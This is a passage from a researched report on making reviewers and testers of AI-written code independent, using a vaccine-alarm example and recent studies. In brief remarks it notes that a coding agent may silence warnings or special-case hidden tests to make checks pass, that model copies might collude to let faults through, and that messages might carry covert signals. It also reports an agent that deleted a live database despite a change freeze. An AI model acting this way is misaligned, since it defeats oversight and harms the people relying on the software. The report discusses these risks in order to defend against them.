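The researchers then asked models which of two programs was better, without saying who wrote them. Only Claude Haiku showed a clear preference for its own work. It chose its own program over DeepSeek's in 75% of cases, while a third model judging the same pairs chose Claude Haiku's in 63%, leaving a self-preference of about 12 percentage points. Much of this seems to have been a preference for well-documented code, since Claude Haiku also tended to choose the documented program when neither was its own.

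To test whether style explained the preference, Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments, built-in descriptions and type labels from all the programs, gave local variables neutral names such as v0 and v1, and standardised the layout. The programs still passed the same tests. Claude Haiku's self-preference fell from 11.8 points to −1.1, meaning it no longer preferred its own programs.

This resembles the sanitising that lets a bank's analysts share market information, and it has the same weakness, because disguised information can still reveal its source. A simple statistical program trained on the models' code could distinguish between the models that had written the normalised programs, correctly in 93% to 96% of pairs that included GPT-5 and 58% to 83% of the others. A model trained to recognise its own code might therefore succeed where these models failed.

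The two studies are compatible if a model responds to familiar text without being able to tell who wrote it, though neither tested that explanation. For a clinic, *Style, Not Self* is mildly reassuring about a reviewer that starts in a new context. However, the programs averaged only 7 to 20 lines, and GPT-5 was the only leading model among the five. Stripping the style from every change seems excessive, since good variable names help a reviewer understand the code. Removing the comments before the first reading is easier to justify, because they often contain the author's reasoning.

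### Tests that copy the code's errors

In the table, the reviewer can see the code but the test writer cannot, because a test needs an expected result and a model that has seen the code tends to take that result from the code.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) asked five of the smaller current models to write programs from short descriptions and kept only the faulty programs. They then had the model that wrote each program write tests for it under different conditions. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

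Tests written in a new context from the description alone detected 25% of the faults, while tests written in the conversation that had produced the faulty program detected about 14%. But a new context did not help if it included the program, which lowered detection by 13 percentage points on average, to about 12%. Removing the description and leaving just the program lowered detection by only about two more points.

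The loss came from the oracle, meaning the expected result that each test checks against. Tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than the other tests but detected more faults, so their expected results must have been correct more often. Asking the model to reason step by step, summarise the program first or check its own tests did not make up the difference, although some of these methods produced many more tests. Tests written from deliberately vague descriptions also found more faults than tests written from the original description plus the program.

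Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, found the same problem with 318 functions from real Java projects, each of which had a bug that was later fixed. When 11 models wrote tests from the buggy versions, 3.8% of the tests required the buggy behaviour and 3.0% revealed the bug. When the models wrote tests from the fixed versions, those figures were 0.5% and 8.5%.

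A real project doesn't have the fixed version, so Zhao and colleagues tried something close to a clean room. A model read the buggy function and wrote a short description of what it was meant to do. The model then wrote tests from this description without being shown the function's code. The table shows the average results per model. In every case the model also saw the function's name and some of the surrounding code.

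| What the model had when it wrote the tests | Tests that demanded the bug | Tests that revealed the bug | Functions with a revealed bug (of 318) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 138 | 104 | 45 |
| Buggy code and description | 146 | 122 | 52 |
| Description only | 113 | 187 | 73 |
| Description only, written after a search for flaws | 87 | 230 | 87 |
| Neither | 64 | 95 | 55 |

Replacing the code with the description helped, but giving the model both made little difference. The best results came when the model first looked for likely flaws and then described a version without them. When the model was asked to do the same search but could still see the code as it wrote the tests, the tests were much worse, and 174 required the buggy behavior while 138 revealed the bug.

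The models that wrote the best tests from correct code were also misled most often by buggy code, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a more capable model will solve the problem. Some of this pattern, however, arises because some models write more tests than others.

Many test-generation tools make matters worse by running each new test on the current code and repairing or dropping it if it fails. This is sensible when the code is right, but when the code is wrong, the tool discards the tests that found the fault. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three large scientific software projects and had a model write tests in this way, except that they kept the tests that still failed after the last repair. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed only when the fault was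 present, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it.

After several later changes, 83% to 91% of such tests still passed only on the faulty code. An engineer who corrected the vaccine alarm would see a test fail and might conclude that the correction was wrong. The researchers chose faults that the projects' existing tests had missed, so the percentages don't describe ordinary code, but tests that pass only on faulty code would probably discourage corrections there too.

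A model's tests can catch errors in its own code. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, followed the development of a 21,000-line program for which Claude models wrote all the code and all the tests. In 14.3% of the cases in which the AI generated code, the AI-written tests later caught an error in that code. Leith's method can count only the errors that the tests caught, so it doesn't show how many errors the code and the tests shared.

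The specification is also an imperfect source of expected results. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that expected results based on a written specification improved fault detection but were still too unreliable to use without human checks. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, even the better method missed three-quarters of the faults, although the researchers had deliberately chosen faults that were hard to expose.

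### Where the barrier leaks

An agent in a new context can still receive the author's reasoning by other routes:

- **Shared memory.** Some agents save notes for later sessions. If the author saves "missing readings count as 0" and the reviewer loads the same notes, the new context achieves nothing. Each role needs its own notes, or none.
- **Code comments.** A comment such as "no reading means no heat, so 0 is safe" presents the author's argument right beside the mistake. A simple program can remove comments before the first reading.
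- **Change descriptions.** Authors usually attach a summary to each change. "Handles power cuts safely" tells the reviewer the conclusion it is supposed to reach, so the system should hold the summary back along with the explanation.
- **The author's own tests.** These normally arrive in the same change as the code. A test that expects silence during a power cut makes the author's decision look like a requirement. The reviewer should see such tests late, and nobody should count them as independent evidence.

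Hidden tests can also leak to the author. If the author learns that a test called "power cut, no readings" failed, it knows what the test contains and can add a special case that passes the test without fixing the general problem. *AutoOnboarder* (2026) limits this risk in a system where one agent trains another. The correct answers stay on a separate virtual machine, and the training agent receives only an approximate score and written comments on each case. An author that could resubmit its code many times would still learn a good deal from those comments. A single overall pass or fail reveals much less, but it also makes real faults harder to fix.

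*L3M* (2026) shows how strict a complete barrier would have to be. Its design divides work on a private project between one agent that can read the files and another that can use the internet, and the two communicate only by messages. Each message must have a fixed size, because its length could otherwise carry information. The designer must also count or rule out every other route, including shared files and the timing and number of messages. Such strictness makes sense when somebody is trying to steal secrets. Unless the clinic suspects its author agent of sending signals, closing the ordinary routes is enough.

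The code also reveals some of the author's thinking. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that limiting what crosses a boundary doesn't prevent inferences from what still gets through. A reviewer that sees the program replace each missing reading with a zero can tell that the author thought this was acceptable, and may accept it too.

Access rules don't change what a model learned in training. If all three agents are the same model, they share any habit it learned there, however carefully the clinic separates their files.

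### What a checker loses when it is told less

Withholding information has drawbacks, as the last row of the Java results shows. Without the code or a description, the models wrote the fewest tests that passed only if the bug was present, but they also revealed the bug about half as often as with the description. Only 57% of their tests passed on either version of the function, compared with 81% of those written from the description. The rest were mostly wrong guesses about what the function should do, and somebody would have to investigate each failure.

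A barrier that passes on a summary has a different weakness, which is that the summary can carry the bug across, as a clean room's specification can. Zhao and colleagues inspected the descriptions that two of the models wrote after searching for flaws, and found that 15% of one model's and 21% of the other's still contained the original bug. For the first model, those 15% accounted for 24 of the 43 functions with a test that required the bug. The clinic can reduce this risk by giving the test writer the clinic's own specification instead of one that a model has reconstructed from the code.

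Reviewers may need more background than testers. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes review agents with access to the wider codebase and the organisation's documents and communication channels. Those channels may contain the author's reasoning, but they may also contain the nurse's message that the sensor goes dead in a power cut. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a reviewer can look ineffective only because the system hid the evidence it needed. A company that blamed the model might then replace a good reviewer without fixing the lack of access to evidence.

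Separating facts from judgements therefore helps. Leith checked what the Claude models told their user during the project and found them right 94% of the time when they reported or verified a fact, but only 79% of the time when they proposed a design fix. Every checker should have facts such as "the sensor sends nothing during a power cut", preferably after somebody has confirmed them. For a design judgement, such as whether zero is a safe default, the reviewer should reach its own view before reading the author's.

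The best compromise seems to be to withhold the author's explanation until the reviewer has recorded its first findings, although none of these experiments tested this. The reviewer would have to read each change twice, and it may raise some false alarms that one sentence from the author would have prevented. To reduce these, the clinic could borrow another rule from the clean room and let the reviewer send written questions through a person. That person would answer with facts only and add each answer to the specification, where the test writer could use it too.

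## Is a different AI model an independent checker?

An AI checker that starts with an empty context does not have the author's reasoning, but if it is the same model as the author, it has the same training. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that using another company's model as the checker helps somewhat, although different models share many mistakes and a less capable checker can make good code worse.

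### How two separate companies can share a blind spot

Suppose the clinic hires one company to write the vaccine alarm and another to check it. The companies have separate staff, managers and budgets, but the developer's coding agent and the checker's reviewing agent run on the same model. If that model tends to treat missing readings as zero, both companies can miss the mistake.

Ghanem argues that two such companies can meet IEEE 1012's conditions for independence and still share blind spots, as can companies whose models grew out of a common base model or learned from the same public code. In his view, the standards use separate organisations as a rough guide to whether two parties will fail on different cases, and shared training makes that guide unreliable. He suggests that a model rates the patterns it tends to write as unlikely to be wrong, so it tends not to flag them in review. The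 covariance between the author's errors and the checker's misses would then be larger than case difficulty alone would produce.

This is slightly unfair to the standard. Under its rule on shared tools, two companies that rely on the same model might not count as technically independent. Ghanem's argument is strongest for two different models that learned from the same examples, because they are separate tools and the rule doesn't cover them.

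He lists several things that two models can share. The table adapts those that concern the models and the software around them.

| What the author and checker may share | Example | Does using another company's model avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The same public programs and documentation | Usually not |
| Lineage | A base model that both companies adapted | Only partly |
| Later training | The same feedback on what counts as a good answer | Yes |
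| Tools and context | The same agent software, instructions and reference files | Only if the checker changes these as well |

Copies of a model might also deliberately let each other's faults pass. That would be closer to a conflict of interest than to a shared mistake, and none of the experiments below tested for it.

Ghanem hypothesizes, without reporting an experiment, that using different models lowers the coincident-failure ratio, but that which companies made them predicts the ratio poorly. He would consider this refuted if the company names explained most of the variation between pairs of models. Nobody seems to have run that test on authors and checkers, but several studies have tested parts of the idea.

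### Forty-eight programs written by coding agents

The most direct evidence about AI as an author of code comes from Ron and colleagues, who gave Knight and Leveson's 1986 specification to coding agents. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 combinations. The 48 programs that passed the original experiment's entry tests were then run on its million random cases.

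Most of the programs were excellent, and 27 of them never failed. But in 429 cases at least two programs failed together, which is 3.7 times the roughly 115 cases expected if they had failed independently. In 1986 the ratio was about ten.

This comparison makes the agents look more independent than they are. One poor program failed 10,469 cases, and its chance overlaps with other programs account for most of the 115 expected joint failures. Without that program, the expected number would fall to about 31, but at least 419 joint failures would remain, about 13 times as many.

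The main shared fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs used the circle that passes through all three points, but sometimes a smaller circle can contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

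Using a different agent system did little to prevent programs from failing on the same cases. Ron and colleagues looked at pairs in which both programs had failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same cases in 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent systems (55%) and in 34 of the 52 pairs from the same system (65%).

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation fits a smaller group of failures, in which the specification didn't make clear how to measure an angle. It is less convincing for the circle fault, because whether three points fit inside a circle has only one right answer. A clearer specification might have warned the agents about this difficulty, but they seem to have made an ordinary geometrical mistake.

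Majority voting still helped. The researchers tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Since agents can write extra versions cheaply, Ron and colleagues consider voting a useful engineering method.

Much of the improvement came from outvoting the one poor program, though. Without that program, the others would have averaged about 173 failures each. Voting among three programs cut the average failure rate about 17-fold in 1986, but only threefold here.

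The choice of agent may have mattered more than mixing agents. None of the 11 OpenAI Codex programs that passed the entry tests failed any case. This result comes from one problem, with one attempt per combination, so it doesn't show that Codex is generally the best agent. But a customer who used only Codex would have done better here than one who mixed agents for variety.

### How much does a mixture of models gain?

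A single specification might contain an unusual trap. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues instead used 224 programming-contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, following three styles of instruction. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on a larger set of tests.

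They measured how much a majority vote improved reliability, as a share of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed:

**redundancy effectiveness = actual gain from voting ÷ gain expected under independence**

Suppose a typical program solves a problem completely 80% of the time, and a vote among three would raise this to 90% if the programs failed independently. If the vote actually raises it to 84%, the gain is four of the possible ten points, so the vote's effectiveness is 0.4.

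In the experiment, groups of three programs had an effectiveness of 0.43 and groups of five had 0.44. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The table shows the effectiveness of groups of three by whether the programs shared a given feature.

| Feature | Same for all three programs | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
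| Style of instruction | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Using different models therefore helped much more than using different languages, and asking a model for an unconventional solution made very little difference. All 12 models gained more when combined with other models than with copies of themselves. This is good evidence that a different model adds something that another attempt by the same model doesn't.

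However, using different models was not enough to justify assuming independence. The best pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached an effectiveness of 0.59 in groups of three. No combination beat the best single model either. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while groups that combined it with GPT-4.1-mini had 0.97.

Some of the shortfall comes from differences in how hard the tests are, not from training. The calculation of the gain under independence treats all the tests of a problem as equally hard, but even independently written programs tend to fail on the same hard tests, as Eckhardt and Lee described for human programmers. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that the programs' failures overlapped more on tests with extreme or unusual inputs. This affects the comparison between same-model and mixed groups less, because both faced the same problems.

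The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs and found that different failures often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same mistake. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values in the grid were arranged. A clinic that saw two programs fail on different tests could easily conclude that they were independent, even if both were based on the same misunderstanding of the problem.

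Contest problems are short and have precise specifications, so Nogueira and colleagues expect less independence in real projects, where requirements are often vague. That seems likely, though they did not test it. They also left out the largest models available at the time, partly because of cost.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

According to two papers from 2025, more capable models make more similar errors. If so, a second model could become a less independent checker as models improve, and using two of the best models may not be enough to avoid shared errors.

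Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer. They used two public collections of results:

- On HELM, which covered 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. They actually agreed 60% of the time.
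- On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, most questions had nine wrong answers. Random choice would have produced 13% agreement, but the models agreed 42% of the time.

The researchers then estimated how much a pair's characteristics added to this agreement. On HELM, agreement was about two percentage points higher if both models came from the same company, and about 13 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added about seven points and a shared basic architecture about eight, while the same increase in accuracy added five.

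These results give Ghanem's hypothesis some support. Company, accuracy and the other recorded characteristics together explained only about a third of the variation on the Hugging Face leaderboard, so company names alone can't have explained most of it. On HELM, Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from another company, Writer, chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. Using one to check the other would have provided almost no independence on those questions.

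*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). Simple agreement is misleading because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of the questions, even if they never make the same mistake. CAPA corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

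It also uses more information than an older measure called error consistency, which records only whether each model was right or wrong. If the right answer is A and two models choose B and C, error consistency counts this as agreement because both were wrong, while Goel and colleagues count it as disagreement. They also use the probability each model gives to each answer, so their measure distinguishes a model that barely prefers B from one that is almost certain of it. With this measure, they too found that errors became more alike as models became more capable.

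The trend doesn't necessarily make a second model less useful, because stronger models can make more similar errors and still leave fewer undetected. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer in half of those cases. Comparing their answers would miss the mistake on 10% of all questions. If two stronger models are both wrong on only 4% and give the same wrong answer in three-quarters of those cases, comparison would miss the mistake on 3%.

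Some of the apparent shared errors could also come from mistakes in the official answers. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that answer correctly are both marked wrong. Such questions would make up a larger share of the apparent errors for better models.

For code, Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend: stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. One reason was that weaker models made the same simple errors. On one problem, for example, 254 programs failed because they were too slow. Four models wrote 209 of those programs, and the strongest models wrote none.

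But part of that result may come from how their measure is calculated. It compares the number of tests two programs both fail with the number expected by chance. Suppose there are ten tests. Two programs that each fail only the same test get the maximum score of 3. If one program fails a single test and the other fails that test and four others, the score is only 1, even though the stronger program's only failure is shared. Strong models could therefore score differently from weak ones partly because they fail less often, so it is unclear whether the trend in multiple-choice answers also applies to code.

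Both 2025 papers also tested models as judges, which is closer to reviewing. Kim and colleagues had a model mark other models' answers by comparing them with its own. It accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong wherever it had made a mistake. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for differences in capability. A reviewer may therefore favour the work of similar models as well as its own.

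### Letting one model review another's code

A code reviewer has the program to examine, so it can find a fault without having solved the problem itself. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, using two leading models of early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems, then reviewed both its own drafts and the other model's.

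The reviewer received the problem and the draft but could not run any code. It had to return a final program, which could be the unchanged draft. Hidden tests then showed whether the draft and the final program were each correct.

| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Faulty drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
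| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts was very useful, but GPT-5.5's review of its own drafts achieved more than two-thirds of that improvement. GPT-5.5's review of Claude's drafts made the code worse. GPT-5.5 fixed as many of the faulty drafts as Claude did, but it also broke 13 that had worked. In one case, it replaced a correct method for calculating medians with one that failed the tests.

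Xiang and colleagues conclude that developers should let Claude review GPT-5.5's code and not the other way round. This advice is reasonable for these two models on these problems, but it doesn't show that reviewing is useless when the better model wrote the code. In the experiment, the reviewer's program automatically replaced the draft, so each unnecessary rewrite could do damage. In an ordinary software team, the reviewer would comment on the draft, and the author or a test could reject a bad suggestion.

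The instructions may have made this worse, because they required a final program in every case, with no earlier question about whether the draft needed changes. Xiang and colleagues suggest adding that question and note that a reviewer able to run tests might perform better.

The numbers are also small. The drop after GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts was only just statistically significant, and the difference between the two mixed pairings was not significant. At least one of Claude's fixes involved no programming judgement, since it removed formatting marks that had stopped the test system from reading the program.

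### Two reviews by one model, or one by each

A team that can run two reviews can also choose between asking the same model twice and using two different models. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these options on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten were code, ten were technical tutorials and ten were presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, for a total of 150.

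One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors (57%). Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 64 (43%). The difference was statistically significant and appears to strongly support using a second model.

However, GPT-5.4's review alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. The mixed pair might have done better just because GPT-5.4 was better at this task. Song also compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, on the 29 pieces for which all the reviews had succeeded. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76. That difference was not statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance.

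The two models found somewhat different errors. When Claude reviewed the same piece twice, 52% of the errors that either review found appeared in both. When Claude and GPT-5.4 each reviewed it once, the figure was 46%. But the models were not independent. If they had been, the mixed pair would have missed about 54 of the 150 errors, but it missed 65.

The results also depended on the kind of work. For documents, every version of the review by another model scored higher than every version by Claude. For code, Claude in a new session had the best overall score. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors in code, 40% against Claude's 37%, but a smaller share of its reports matched a planted error, 36% against 47%. There were only ten pieces of each kind, so a larger experiment could give different results. Still, the mixed pair's advantage over all 30 pieces doesn't measure how well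 mixed reviews work for code.

The benefit of using a different model as the reviewer disappeared when that model was weaker. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, found only 20% of the errors per review when it also received the original request, while Claude found 27% without the request.

Using another company's model can create false alarms too. In 136 of the 1,995 false reports from other companies' models, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool in the work didn't exist. Song thinks this may reflect differences in training data. For instance, a reviewer trained before a library came out might think it was made up. Someone has to check these claims, but that is quick to do.

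Song admits several weaknesses that make the exact percentages unreliable:

- The records of Claude's reviews contain no original model output. Song excluded one set of them because most of the text also appeared in the script that had created the files.
- A program decided whether a report matched a planted error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It could give credit for naming the right line without identifying the fault.
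- The work was in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English. The matching program compared keywords, so it may have missed correct findings in those reviews.
- Claude's three sets of reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, a wide variation. The main comparison used the best of them.

According to Song's logs, Claude planted the errors on purpose in separate sessions, whereas the errors a Claude reviewer would be expected to miss are those Claude makes without noticing. The experiment therefore shows how much two reviewers overlap with each other, but provides little evidence of how much either shares the author's blind spots.

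### Separating difference from ability

Song's and Xiang's studies have the same basic problem. A different model is usually also a better or worse one, so if a strong model reviews a weak model's code and finds many faults, the reason could be that it has different blind spots or just that it has fewer. If the reviewer's ability explains the result, the clinic should use the best reviewer available, even if that model also wrote the code. If the difference in blind spots matters, a slightly weaker model from elsewhere could be the better choice.

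A design in which every model reviews every model's work can separate the two. Let m(r, a) be the share of author a's faults that reviewer r misses. For two models A and B, the effect of difference is:

**difference effect = ½ × [m(A, A) + m(B, B) − m(A, B) − m(B, A)]**

The first two terms are the miss rates when each model reviews its own code, and the last two are the rates when each reviews the other's. Each model is the reviewer once and the author once in each half, so differences in how well the models review, or in how hard their faults are to see, cancel out. A positive result means models miss more faults in their own code than their general ability would explain.

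Xiang and colleagues tested all four pairings of Claude and GPT-5.5 as writer and reviewer. If a draft that the reviewer failed to fix counts as a miss, Claude missed 70% of its own faults and 21% of GPT-5.5's, while GPT-5.5 missed 36% of its own and 70% of Claude's. On average, the models missed 53% of their own faults and 45.5% of each other's, so the difference effect is roughly 8 percentage points in favour of using a different model.

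That estimate is very uncertain, because Claude produced only ten faulty drafts, and one more fix among them would have changed the result by five points. The mixed pairs also broke 18 working drafts, twice as many as the same-model pairs. After review, 200 of the 232 programs from the mixed pairs were correct, compared with 204 from the same-model pairs, so using a different model brought no overall benefit in this experiment. The choice of reviewer mattered more, since 210 programs were correct after Claude's reviews and 194 after GPT-5.5's.

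A better experiment would use several models of similar ability, because the formula is less reliable when one model is far stronger. A reviewer that already finds nearly everything has little room to improve. The models should include pairs from the same company, pairs that share a base model and pairs with no known connection, to show whether lineage or company predicts the result. All reviewers should have the same information, tools and amount of computation, and each combination should run several times.

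The reviewers should look for both the author's own mistakes and planted faults, so that researchers can estimate the coincident-failure ratio for each pair. Ghanem recommends a separate estimate for each type of fault, since a checker could be independent of the author in handling memory but not in deciding who may see a file. Reviewers should report faults without rewriting the program, so that false alarms aren't confused with misses.

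Such an experiment needs far more faults than Xiang and colleagues had. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 40% to 30% requires roughly 350 faults in each of the two groups being compared. The two models in their study produced only 43 faulty drafts in total. Better models make this harder because they have to write more programs to produce enough faults.

The results would also go out of date quickly. Newer versions have already replaced the leading models in all these studies, and the next version of a reviewer may miss different errors from the last. Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio again whenever either model changes. The clinic might therefore have to repeat the test several times a year, or keep using an older pair of models whose weaknesses it knows.

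## What must check AI-written code from outside the models?

A clinic that relies on models to check each other has to measure their shared weaknesses again whenever a supplier updates one of them. Ordinary checking tools and written specifications avoid this problem because they don't depend on a model's judgement, but they cover only part of what can go wrong. People still have to decide what the software should do, and somebody has to control and pay for the checking.

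### Tools that work by fixed rules

Engineers have long used programs and mathematical methods that check code by fixed rules. The table shows what four of them would catch and miss in a version of the vaccine alarm.

| Tool | How it works | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type checker | Compares each operation with the kinds of value it may receive, without running the program | The program compares a missing reading with 8 | The program replaces a missing reading with 0 |
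| Sanitiser | Monitors how the program uses memory while it runs | When the clocks go back, the program stores a 25th hourly reading in a space meant for 24 | The same fault, if no test covers a 25-hour day |
| Fuzzer | Runs the program on huge numbers of unusual inputs and looks for crashes | With no readings at all, the first version of the alarm divides by zero | The alarm stays silent in a power cut but doesn't crash |
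| Proof | Shows mathematically that the program meets its specification for every input | The program skips the last reading of the day | The specification asks for the average reading |

The type checker is a good example of both the value and the limits of such tools. Suppose the sensor reports a missing reading as None, the Python programming language's marker for "no value", and the author writes this:

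```python
def alarm(readings: list[float | None]) -> bool:
    return any(r > 8 for r in readings)
```

A type checker rejects this because Python can't compare None with a number. The author can remove the error by changing `r > 8` to `(r or 0) > 8`, which turns each missing reading into 0, but then the alarm stays silent while the refrigerator warms up in a power cut. The type checker forced the author to decide how to handle missing readings, but it couldn't check whether the decision was right.

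Ghanem considers tools like these independent of any model for the faults they cover, so their weakness is the faults they don't cover. An analysis tool can't tell that the wrong people have permission to switch off the alarm, for example, unless somebody has written down who should have it. Proofs also depend on assumptions. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved that its code matches its specification, but they acknowledged that the proof assumes the compiler, hardware and start-up code work correctly.

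A coding agent can get around a tool if it can change the tool's settings. Many type checkers also let programmers silence a warning by adding a comment, and an agent told to make every check pass might do that instead of fixing the fault. The clinic should keep the settings where the agent can't change them, and have an ordinary program list every silenced warning for someone to read.

### Does review without a specification compare code with itself?

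Zietsman (2026) argues in *The Specification as Quality Gate* that AI reviewers also need something outside the code to check it against. Zietsman calls a review circular if the reviewer receives only the code, because it then has to infer from the code what the code is supposed to do. A program that stores missing readings as 0 by mistake looks the same as one designed to do so, so the reviewer has no reason to object.

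A model from another company may make different mistakes, but it still has no information about what the clinic wanted. Zietsman therefore treats different models and an external specification as separate requirements. Using a different model makes shared mistakes less likely, and the specification gives the reviewer something to check the code against.

This goes slightly too far, because a reviewer can also draw on what it learned in training. In Zietsman's first experiment, Claude reviewed five short functions without a specification. Each contained one textbook fault, such as the wrong rule for leap years. Claude found all five faults in each of five runs, and Zietsman accepts that this did not support his hypothesis.

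Zietsman then planted five faults that were errors only by the conventions of a particular profession. The descriptions inside the code at first stated those conventions, which accidentally gave Claude a specification, so he replaced them with neutral ones. Claude then found three of the faults in every run and a fourth in four of the five runs. It never found the last, a method of estimating interest rates that bond traders would consider wrong. Each time, it raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the code correct.

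The third experiment used five new faults and reviewers from four suppliers. The table shows in how many of five runs each reviewer found the fault.

| What the faulty function handled | Claude | OpenAI Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| The "gas day" in energy supply | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| The order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
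| Ship identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total out of 25** | **15** | **15** | **20** | **7** |

The fuel function swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft, which should be 30 and 45 minutes respectively. In every run, Claude's explanation gave the swapped figures as the official rule, so a customer who trusted it would have been worse off than with no review. Gemini's output had the rule right, which is a reason to use a second model. But none of the reviewers caught the error in medical coding, and more runs of the same four models would probably not have helped.

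Tests written in advance caught every fault in all three experiments. This is weak evidence for specifications because, as Zietsman points out, he wrote the tests to catch faults he had planted. The experiments show that models lack information about some rules, but not that a typical specification would have included those rules. He also didn't compare reviewers with and without a specification. He cites an industrial trial in which developers' adoption of an AI reviewer's suggestions rose by 90.9% when the reviewer worked from specifications written by people. However, developers can adopt more suggestions even if the reviewer finds no more faults.

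The argument is strongest for facts that have never been made public. A model may well have learned in training that vaccines spoil above 8 °C, but it can't have learned there that this clinic's sensor sends nothing during a power cut, so somebody at the clinic has to write that down.

### When the specification is wrong or AI-written

Zietsman recommends writing specifications as scenarios that an ordinary program can run after every change. One for the alarm might be: "Given that the last reading was 5 °C, when no reading arrives for 15 minutes, then the alarm sounds." This scenario would have exposed the program that stores missing readings as 0. It would also guard against later damage, such as an agent removing a check that looked unnecessary while tidying the code.

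The specification can be wrong, as the clinic's first one was. Zietsman accepts this objection and would leave such errors to user testing and observation of how people use the software.

Another objection is that a model may write the specification too. Zietsman welcomes the help, because writing scenarios by hand is slow. He cites a study at BMW in which a model produced scenarios from written requests in under five minutes, often saving a developer a full day's work per feature. But the time saved doesn't show that the scenarios describe the right behaviour. If the model that wrote the alarm also drafts its scenarios, one of them might read "when a reading is missing, then the program counts it as 0". The review would be circular again, and the mistake would be harder to challenge because it would now be an official requirement.

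The best answer to this objection is that a nurse can read a scenario more easily than code, and she would probably object to that sentence as soon as she saw it. She would have more trouble noticing that none of 40 sensible scenarios mentioned a power cut, so she should list the situations that worry her before she reads the model's draft.

Zietsman would use AI review mainly to find problems in a program's overall structure, such as a redesign abandoned halfway. This seems too narrow, since Claude found every textbook fault in his first experiment. He also acknowledges that no controlled study has isolated the structural faults he wants AI reviewers to look for.

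### What is left for people

Ghanem doesn't think that a person has to approve everything an AI system does. He points to a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which automated systems worked without human help. They found 54 of 63 planted security flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found. Where a tool can check the result and somebody can easily undo it, he would let such systems run unsupervised. He leaves these responsibilities to people:

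- **Deciding what the system should do.** A model can draft the alarm's specification, but only the clinic can settle whether a power cut should wake the nurse at night. Ghanem doesn't claim that the clinic will always decide well, only that it has the right to decide.
- **Answering for it.** Present rules hold people and organisations responsible for an AI system's risks, not the system itself. In 2025, a coding agent deleted a live database although its user had declared a freeze on changes, and the head of the company that ran the agent had to answer for it publicly.
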